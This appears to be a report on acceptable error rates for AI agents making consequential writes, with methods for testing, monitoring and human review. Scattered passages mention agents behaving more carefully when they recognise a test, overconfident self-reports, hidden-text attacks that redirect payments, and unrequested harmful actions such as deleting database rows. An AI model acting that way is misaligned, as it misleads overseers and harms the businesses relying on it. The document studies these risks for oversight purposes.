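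The limits wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable agent anyway, because they cover only debits. An agent that pays suppliers by bank transfer sends credits, which push money out of the company's own account. This exemption doesn't justify a looser limit, because recovering a mistaken credit depends on the recipient's cooperation. If the company adopted the 0.5% limit for its 100,000 annual payments, it would accept 500 wrong ones a year, 50 times the budget of ten in the earlier example. Even the network average of 0.03% would mean 30 wrong payments a year.

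### Company accounts

Auditors accept some errors in a company's accounts, as long as the errors aren't material. An error is material if a reasonable person relying on the accounts would probably consider it important. A common rule of thumb is that a misstatement of less than 5% is immaterial.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) warns against relying on the rule that errors of up to 5% are immaterial. It describes a company whose errors together overstate its net income by 4%. Managers and the auditor conclude that the errors are immaterial because no item is off by more than 5%. The bulletin rejects that reasoning and says the company can use 5% as a first step but should also look at the circumstances.

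A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a breach of a loan agreement, increases managers' pay or conceals an illegal transaction. The bulletin gives the staff's views and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

Managers don't treat 5% as a limit either. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most cases, managers judged an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot. The SEC had already raised questions in these cases, so they may not be typical.

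Materiality depends on the dollar size of the errors, so it barely limits how many wrong writes an agent can make. Suppose the accounts-payable company earns $10 million a year, which makes the threshold $500,000 under the 5% rule of thumb. If the agent gets 500 of 500,000 entries wrong and each overstates costs by $200, the total is $100,000, or 1% of earnings, which is below the threshold. The agent would exceed the threshold if its only error were entering a $600,000 invoice twice, because that would overstate costs by 6% of earnings.

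The company can't rely on errors cancelling out, because the staff want it to consider each misstatement separately as well as the total. They also quote an accounting standard that makes the test stricter for this office. The amount a company owes its suppliers is easier to measure than the likely cost of a lawsuit, so an error that would be trivial in the lawsuit estimate may be material in accounts payable.

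The staff are especially suspicious of small errors that managers make on purpose to improve reported earnings, but a footnote excludes insignificant errors that arise in recurring processes in the normal course of business. An agent's occasional wrong account code would presumably fall within that exclusion.

### Government payments

US federal programmes have to control improper payments, which are payments that should not have been made or that were too high or too low. Under the Payment Integrity Information Act of 2019, an agency must estimate and publish a programme's improper payments if they are likely to exceed $100 million a year, or to exceed both $10 million and 1.5% of the programme's spending. If the published rate reaches 10%, the agency is out of compliance and has to give Congress a plan to fix it.

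The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, had a national error rate above that level in fiscal year 2025, at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to Oklahoma Farm Report's *USDA Announces FY 2025 State Payment Error Rates in SNAP*. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* divides the rate into overpayments of 9.28% and underpayments of 1.33%. CBPP is a think tank that opposes the law described below.

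The percentages are shares of benefit dollars, which can differ greatly from the share of cases that are wrong. Suppose a state pays 1,000 households $200 each and overpays 100 of them by $20. It has made a mistake in 10% of cases, but its payment error rate is 1%. The rate also covers only benefits that a state has issued, so it excludes eligible households that the state wrongly refuses. An operator who counted an agent's errors in this way would miss cases where the agent should have acted but didn't.

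CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* attributes these errors largely to honest mistakes by state workers and households, and to computer systems that apply the rules incorrectly, rather than to fraud.

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost from fiscal year 2028, as Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) explains. A state will pay 5% of benefits if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or more.

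These steps can make a tiny difference in accuracy expensive. If a state issues $1 billion in benefits a year and its error rate rises from 5.9% to 6%, it gets another $1 million of benefits wrong and owes $50 million.

At the top of the scale, a state can owe less by making more errors. According to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026), states with an error rate of at least 13.34% in 2025 don't have to start paying until at least fiscal year 2029. Alaska, whose error rate was over 23%, benefits from this delay. If the same $1 billion state had an error rate of 13.3% and its 2025 result determined its share, it would owe $150 million for 2028, but at 13.34% it would owe nothing that year.

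APHSA, which represents state human-services agencies, counts ten states with error rates below 6%, seven whose payments are delayed and 36 that may have to start paying in 2028. (The count includes the District of Columbia and some territories.) The 6% limit is therefore lower than the error rate most agencies achieve. Agencies also had little time to respond, because the law passed less than three months before the 2025 fiscal year ended. Pottebaum (2025), in *One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, estimates that the nutrition changes will shift $15 billion a year to the states. Saving federal money probably influenced the choice of these limits at least as much as any judgement about how much harm an error does.

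### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than these examples by applying a review scheme to an AI system that makes consequential decisions. The system, from the health technology company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. Utah waived its rules for the trial, and the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

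Utah and Doctronic signed the terms of their trial in October 2025, and the trial began in January 2026. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors' involvement decreases in stages. A newer trial by Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels, follows the same plan with smaller numbers. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's stages, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the conditions for moving between them.

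| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure set | At least 95% |
| Missed "hard stops" allowed | No figure set | None |

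A hard stop is a case that the app must pass to a doctor at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug.

Press accounts of Doctronic's stages vary. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be a much larger number. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed terms require doctors to review every case in that stage.

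In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before deciding on the rest. Per 1,000 requests, the AI therefore recommended 720 renewals, about 65 of which the reviewing doctor would not yet have approved. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious, or about 87 per 1,000 requests.

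When the first doctor wanted more information about a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it and usually thought it was fine, so the 9% disagreement rate doesn't mean that 9% of the renewals were wrong. Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one doctor. Because second doctors reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although Utah has started an independent evaluation.

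If Utah applied Nolla's 95% standard to Doctronic, the AI would fail on the figure based on the first doctor's opinion and pass on the one that lets a second doctor overrule the first. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* adds that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If doctors agree with one another only around 91% of the time, even an excellent doctor might miss a 95% target, though agreement on acne may be higher.

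The severity of the disagreements is more reassuring than the rate. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses found at most "minor-to-moderate" risk in the disputed cases. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

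In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic trial immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state later removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay.

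The latest report, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Hungarian news site Origo, October 2026), describes the trial as still in its first stage. Utah has therefore not yet accepted any agreement rate as good enough for Doctronic to work without prior approval. The trial's results so far are for an AI that drafts prescriptions for doctors to approve, and an agent that writes without approval would lack that protection.

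Nolla's standard of no missed hard stops is the strictest limit in either trial, but it may be easy to meet. If only three of the first 100 patients have a condition that should trigger a hard stop, the app meets the standard by catching those three cases.

### Rules that name no number

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. Agencies from five other countries took part. According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies' main reason is that a model can produce a plausible but false answer, and an operator who relies on it may create unsafe conditions or damage equipment.

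"Safety" here means physical safety, so the sentence does not clearly forbid an agent from lowering a temperature setpoint to save energy. But as the earlier reactor example showed, a bad setpoint can create an emergency even when the agent has no safety role. The agencies also say language models typically belong in a company's business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. An agent that writes setpoints directly would go well beyond the role they describe for language models.

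The guidance for operators contains no maximum error rate. In one fictional example, a company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The agencies limit the system's data collection to 80% of the network's bandwidth, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". An engineer can measure bandwidth before installing anything, while a suitable rate of false alarms depends on the consequences of each one and how many the staff can handle, which the agencies couldn't know for every plant.

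Rules written for AI don't set an acceptable error rate either. The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Providers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stop them if necessary. An accounts-payable agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an AI that decides who receives public benefits is. Singapore's IMDA framework asks companies to limit what an agent can do and to require human approval for important actions.

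A declared accuracy rate is still useful to a buyer if it comes with the type of task and the unit counted, because "99% accurate" could refer to fields, entries or whole invoices.

### Do limits get stricter as the harm gets worse?

In these cases, authorities seem to accept error rates of around 1% when people can get a mistake corrected, and far lower rates when a mistake could injure someone, though this pattern may be too simple.

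In industry, even the loosest level in IEC 61508 for continuously operating safety functions allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Cybersecurity agencies advise against any use of language models in safety decisions.

The financial limits fit less well, since they run from 0.5% to 15%. Much of that range exists because the limits count different things. Nacha's 15% includes debits that fail because the customer has run out of money, and SNAP's 6% is a share of dollars. The chance of redress explains some of the rest, because an account holder can dispute a debit and get the money back. It doesn't explain SNAP's limit very well, because a state can make up an underpayment later but the household needs to eat in the meantime.

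In medicine, Nolla can reduce doctors' involvement even if they disagree with 5% of its prescriptions, which is ten times Nacha's limit for unauthorised debits. A wrong prescription can cause physical harm, but the higher rate is accepted partly because acne creams are fairly safe and disagreements are often a matter of judgement, and partly because a separate, much stricter limit covers the dangerous cases, in which patients should not receive the drug at all.

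Nacha similarly sets a much lower limit for unauthorised debits than for returns overall, and the SEC's staff won't let a company dismiss an error that hides a crime because it is small. The overall limit can therefore be quite loose if serious errors have their own limit, as they do in the accounts-payable office's budget. A single limit of 0.5% on all the office's writes would permit 2,500 errors a year, and all of them could be in suppliers' bank details.

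Most of these limits also don't depend on volume, so a company that sends ten times as many debits can have ten times as many disputed ones and stay under Nacha's limit. The federal law on improper payments partly avoids this because its $100 million threshold applies even if that amount is a small share of the programme's spending.

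## How can an operator show that an agent meets the required rate?

An operator can show an error rate of 0.1% or 0.01% by checking enough of the agent's writes. Testing alone can't show a rate near one in a billion, and showing that an agent meets even a much looser limit is also difficult when the writes in question are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose someone checks n of the agent's writes and finds no errors. If errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with it, set that chance to 5% and solve for p. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3. That gives

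p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an operator who sees no errors in n writes can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate, p, is below 3/n, in the sense that an agent with a higher rate would get through n writes without an error less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to the accounts-payable office's limits and to a plant controller.

| Kind of write | Maximum p | Error-free writes needed | Time the agent takes to make them |
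|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | 0.1% | 3,000 | 2 working days |
| Payment | 0.01% | 30,000 | 15 weeks |
| Change to bank details | 0.005% | 60,000 | 30 years |
| Setpoint, once a minute | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Somebody also has to check each write against its source. At three minutes each, 30,000 payments would take 1,500 hours.

An agent that only just meets the limit will nearly always fail this test. If its true error rate on payments is half the limit, it has a 22% chance of making 30,000 without an error, and even at a tenth of the limit the chance is only 74%. The operator can instead plan a longer test, with about 47,000 payments if one error is allowed and 63,000 if two are. The operator has to choose the length in advance, because extending a test after each failure makes an agent that exceeds the limit more likely to pass.

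### Why testing can't show very low rates

The classic argument that testing can't confirm very low failure rates comes from aviation, where critical software may have to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that one copy of software with that failure rate would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough, because the remaining bugs appear more and more rarely. For one program, they estimate that the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the requirement would take 340,000 years to appear.

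*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from past operation to future reliability. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After a year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is therefore only 50%.

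One reply is to test faster, which Butler and Finelli accept can work for slow systems. If software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Simulated invoices would let an operator test an agent quickly too. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that once computers make long tests practical, testing is limited by how far one can trust the test equipment and its answers. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

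An operator can also combine test results with engineers' prior knowledge. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", and calculates the worst case consistent with that belief and the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends this method to predict future failure-free operation. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, more failure-free results can eventually reduce confidence, unless the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. An assessor might be 70% sure that a simple reactor shutdown program is faultless, but nobody could reasonably be that sure about a language model.

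Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, argues that the accident rate can be far lower than the failure rate that testing can show, because other safeguards prevent most accidents and engineers fix faults after release. In his example, aircraft software has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The fault then causes about ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the fleet's lifetime, provided the aircraft are grounded during repairs. Even if they keep flying and each repair takes three months, fixing faults cuts the accident rate about a hundredfold.

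This argument works well for software whose faults engineers can remove one at a time, but it is weaker for a language model, because a new instruction that fixes one mistake may cause others. Bishop also acknowledges that early users may face more risk and that regulators don't currently accept such arguments.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, but probably not practical in every case. That fits the office's limits quite well, since the office can test ledger entries and payments but can't wait 30 years for enough changes to bank details. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that when analyses claim accidents are extremely unlikely, even intensive and expensive ones often turn out to be wrong.

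### Correlated errors and faulty answers

The rule of three assumes that the checked writes are independent. When they are correlated, they provide only as much evidence as a smaller number of independent writes, called the effective sample size.

In the earlier example, errors on the same day had a correlation of 0.01. Under that model, 15 error-free days, or 30,000 writes, give only as much evidence as about 4,500 independent writes, so they show only that p is below about 0.07%. To show that p is below 0.01%, the agent would need about 99 error-free days, or 198,000 writes. If staff spread the checks out by checking 200 random writes a day, they would need only about 55,000 checks, but these would take 273 working days.

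Repeated runs of the same test may add little independent evidence. Running 300 invoices 100 times each produces 30,000 results, but if the agent always misreads the same kind of invoice, there are only 300 pieces of evidence, enough to show an error rate of 1%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines safety results published by AI developers. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counts tasks on which the model had 30 attempts. Neither count can be treated directly as a number of independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0% is also hard to interpret without the number of trials and the rounding rule, because a rate above zero may have been rounded down.

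Mistakes in the answer key limit how low an error rate a test can measure. Even the most accurate of the clinical data-entry methods described earlier got 0.14% of fields wrong. If the office used an answer key of that quality, a perfect agent would appear to make 14 times the permitted number of errors on payments. Rechecking every disagreement between the agent and the key removes these false errors, but it can't find cases where both are wrong in the same way.

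Checkers also miss some errors. If they catch only a share h of them, the upper limit on p after a clean sample rises from 3/n to 3/(hn). For example, if checkers catch half of all errors, finding none in 30,000 payments shows only that p is below 0.02%.

A language model is a cheap way to check an agent's work, but how well it does depends on the question. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports that two model judges had an agreement score of 0.58 when they classified agents' behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.91 when they compared the agents' answers with known correct ones. Asking a model whether the ledger entry matches the invoice is therefore much better than asking it whether the agent did a good job.

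### Sampling by value

Auditors often care more about how many dollars are wrong than how many entries, so they sample dollars. This is called monetary-unit sampling. The sample size for 95% confidence, if the auditor expects no errors, is

3 × total value / tolerable misstatement.

Suppose the company records $50 million of supplier payments a year and can tolerate a misstatement of $500,000. The formula gives a sample size of 300. The auditor divides $50 million by 300 to get an interval of about $166,667, picks a random dollar from the first interval, and then takes every 166,667th dollar after it. The auditor checks the whole payment that contains each selected dollar.

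The rule of three applies to dollars as it does to writes. If 1% of the recorded dollars were wrong, a sample of 300 would miss all the wrong ones about 5% of the time. A clean sample therefore gives 95% confidence that the payments are overstated by less than 1%, or $500,000.

The method is very good at finding large errors, because the sample always includes any payment of $166,667 or more, but it is poor at finding small ones. If the agent sends 500 payments of $200 to the wrong suppliers, a total of $100,000, the sample misses all of them about 55% of the time.

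Understatements are even harder to detect, because a $10,000 invoice that the agent enters as $100 has a hundredth of its proper chance of selection, and an invoice it never enters has none. To find them, the auditor has to start from suppliers' statements and look for the matching entries in the ledger. Changes to bank details have no dollar value of their own, so they also need a separate sample.

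### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent proposes each write, people do the work as before, and someone compares the results. The agent's mistakes do no harm, and the test uses the company's real invoices.

Clerks also make mistakes, in about 1.4% of invoice entries by the earlier estimate, so even a perfect agent would differ from them on about 42 of 3,000 entries. An agent exactly at its 0.1% limit would make only about 3 errors in that many entries. Someone has to investigate every difference to find out whether the agent or the clerk was wrong.

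Shadow running also can't show what happens when the agent's writes take effect. The agent sends no real payments, so it can't lose the bank's reply and pay twice. People keep the ledger, so the agent never reads its own earlier mistakes. An agent can therefore do well in a shadow run but worse in live use, where its errors can spread.

Staged release closes this gap gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which each stage of a self-driving car's release depends on a cautious estimate of the car's chance of running without failure for a limited period. Safe operation during that period then supports a somewhat longer one.

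In a simple version, the office would let the agent make new payments without prior approval, up to a tenth of the number it has already made without error. After 3,000 error-free payments, it could make 300 more. Its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the expected number of errors in the new batch is at most 0.3. After 30,000 error-free payments, it could make 3,000 more with the same limit on expected errors. Each batch would count as evidence only after staff had checked it. The office should also start with small payments, but success with those is weak evidence that the agent can handle large or unusual ones.

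### Monitoring after release

A control chart plots a count over time and marks a limit that the count should rarely exceed by chance, usually three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose staff find every wrong write and the agent averages 2 a day. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is 1.4 and the chart raises an alarm at 7 errors in a day. It gives about one false alarm a year and takes nine working days on average to detect a doubling of the error rate. With the correlated errors of the earlier example, the standard deviation is 6.5 and the chart raises an alarm only at 22 errors in a day, so it is much worse at detecting a modest change.

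Staff won't find every error. If they check 100 random writes a day, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% will produce one error in the sample every ten days on average, so a chart of daily counts will mostly show zeros. A sequential test, which accumulates evidence over many days, is more useful.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a test of this kind that works like a series of bets. The operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each checked write by

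1 + κ(α − r),

where α is the maximum error rate, r is 1 if the write is wrong and 0 if it is right, and κ is the size of the bet. If the true error rate is α or higher, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore look at the results every day and stop as soon as it does.

With α at 0.01% and κ at 0.5, the score reaches 20 after about 60,000 error-free writes. That is twice as many as the fixed test's 30,000, but one error doesn't end the test. It halves the score, which takes about 14,000 more error-free writes to recover. Reversing the bet so that errors raise the score turns the test into an alarm for error rates above α.

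### When the agent or its work changes

All this evidence comes from one agent doing one mix of work. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failure restores confidence. A new model version is a much larger change than most fixes, and a new prompt can affect every write.

Some of the old evidence may still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much for a self-driving car that moves to a new area with fewer hazards. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence in the car's safety is 84.4% without any earlier evidence, and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area. More failure-free scenarios from the old area would barely raise that figure.

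When the model changes, the office can reuse its answer key more fully than its test results. Once staff have checked 30,000 payments, they can run a new model on the same invoices and investigate only the payments that differ from the checked answers. This is a strong reason to keep the checked cases and to stop a supplier from replacing the model without notice.

Old invoices still won't fully reproduce live work. New suppliers may use unfamiliar formats, and other programs may change a record while the agent is using it. Fraudsters are a harder problem because they can keep trying until they find an invoice that fools the agent, so a random sample of honest invoices is a poor guide to how often they will succeed. A language model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than in real work.

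### Does the agent know when it is wrong?

An agent could meet a stricter limit by acting only when it is confident and passing the other cases to a person. This depends on the calibration and discrimination of its confidence. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate, so writes made with 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time. Discrimination means confidence is higher for correct writes than for incorrect ones. An agent that is correct 99.9% of the time and always reports 99.9% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help find the errors.

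*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge finished work by agents built on the same model, using 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success, but 35% of the attempts had succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Given a random success and a random failure, the models had a 51% to 58% chance of rating the success as more likely to be correct, where guessing would achieve 50%. Telling the models to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its confidence about equally for successful and failed attempts, so it became no better at telling them apart.

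Newer models are better calibrated, according to Rabanser and colleagues, but their confidence has become better at separating successes from failures only on the airline tasks, not on GAIA's research tasks. Some of the apparent overconfidence on the airline tasks came from faulty answer keys, which led to confident, correct agents being marked wrong. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested four models with tools on computer-aided design. Their average reported confidence was between 93% and 100%, while their success rates ranged from 54% to 100%. The model that succeeded 54% of the time reported an average confidence of 98%.

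Silent errors are harder for agents to notice than errors a tool reports. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) put faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none.

Training can help an agent predict its own failures. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether its whole attempt would succeed. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, its discrimination between successes and failures rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%. But a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output did as well or better in two of the three. The model was better at recognising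 tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In an accounts-payable office, that might be enough to hand off difficult kinds of invoice, but not to catch an occasional slip on an easy one.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control turns a risk score into a rule for when to act, even if the score is badly calibrated. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate phones. A separate model gives each proposed action a risk score. The operator then takes n past actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless and finds the highest threshold for which

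(harmful actions at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The agent carries out new actions that score at or below the threshold and holds back the rest. On average, the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and carried out is then at most α.

Suppose the office has 9,999 checked payments and wants a limit of 0.1%. It can choose the highest threshold that would have let through no more than 9 wrong payments. For a limit of 0.01%, the threshold must let through none. The rule of three requires 30,000 payments with no errors for the 0.01% limit because it gives 95% confidence, whereas the conformal guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of checked payments.

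The formula Feng and colleagues use for the guarantee also limits harmful actions carried out as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. Most operators would expect a share of the actions it carries out, which is how Feng and colleagues describe the limit. If the agent carries out only half of the actions it proposes, a 1% limit allows up to 2% of those carried out to be harmful.

Kotte instead limits the error rate among the outputs that the system lets through, and calculates the smallest share it must hold back. For an agent with error rate p and a limit of α, that share is (p − α)/(1 − α). To cut its error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the accounts-payable agent would have to hold back at least 0.09% of its writes, or 450 a year. This minimum assumes a score that ranks the wrong writes as the riskiest. If the score can't distinguish wrong writes from correct ones, the only safe choice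 is to hold back every write.

Conformal methods also assume exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the checked ones. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate exceeded the limit, and the system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests thresholds as the agent works instead of relying on a fixed set of past cases, and it releases no output until a threshold passes. But it requires checking every output, including those it holds back, so it poorly suits an office that wants to check less.

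A single limit on the average error rate can also hide a dangerous group of errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that use hidden text to change where an agent sends something, such as the account that receives a payment. These destination fields made up about 12% of all fields, so an average limit of 1% could allow about 8% of them to be wrong if all the errors fell there.

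Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of field. The lowest error rate this method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of checked examples of that kind, and this is optimistic if several examples come from the same task. They had at least 145 checked examples of destination fields for each model, enough to guarantee a 1% limit. They had at most 22 for passwords and other credentials, and the lowest rate they could guarantee for these averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

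## Does human approval catch wrong writes?

Human approval catches some wrong writes, but often fewer than reviewers believe. In recent experiments, people stopped between about 14% and 60% of the errors they reviewed. Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a working ledger does, and people tend to miss errors more often when they are rare.

### Approving one command at a time

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. The dangerous command did not run even if a tester approved it.

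Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, a separate AI check on each action, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

If reviewers in the accounts-payable office caught 13.6% of wrong writes, they would miss 432 of the agent's 500 wrong writes a year even if they looked at every write. The $2 review of a $500 write from the earlier example would then pay for itself only above an error rate of 2.9%, instead of 0.8%.

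The testers would also have added very little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have stopped about 16.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general figure. Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed their own work. People who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner, which may explain part of the decline. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

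Anthropic also found that in real use, users approve 97% of permission requests, which it interprets as a sign of habit. The figure is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if 99.9% were harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that allowed any shell command, outright or in effect, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

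Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with sessions that used the classifier, all of which its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the classifier sessions.

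Those percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. In an invented example, the safety systems flag 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 classifier sessions. The classifier group would have 72 seriously harmful sessions and the manual group 63, despite the classifier group's lower percentage. The two groups may also have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

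### Reviewing finished work

Reviewers who check finished work do better, but they still miss many errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of these on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics. Epocrates notes that each faulty draft got past 13 to 15 doctors, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually difficult draft. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

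In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke one of the requirements but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

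In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks, but their extra checks often couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. Two more fixes came from reading and editing the code directly.

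Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. So an office should probably prefer reviewers who know accounts payable well to ones who know the agent well.

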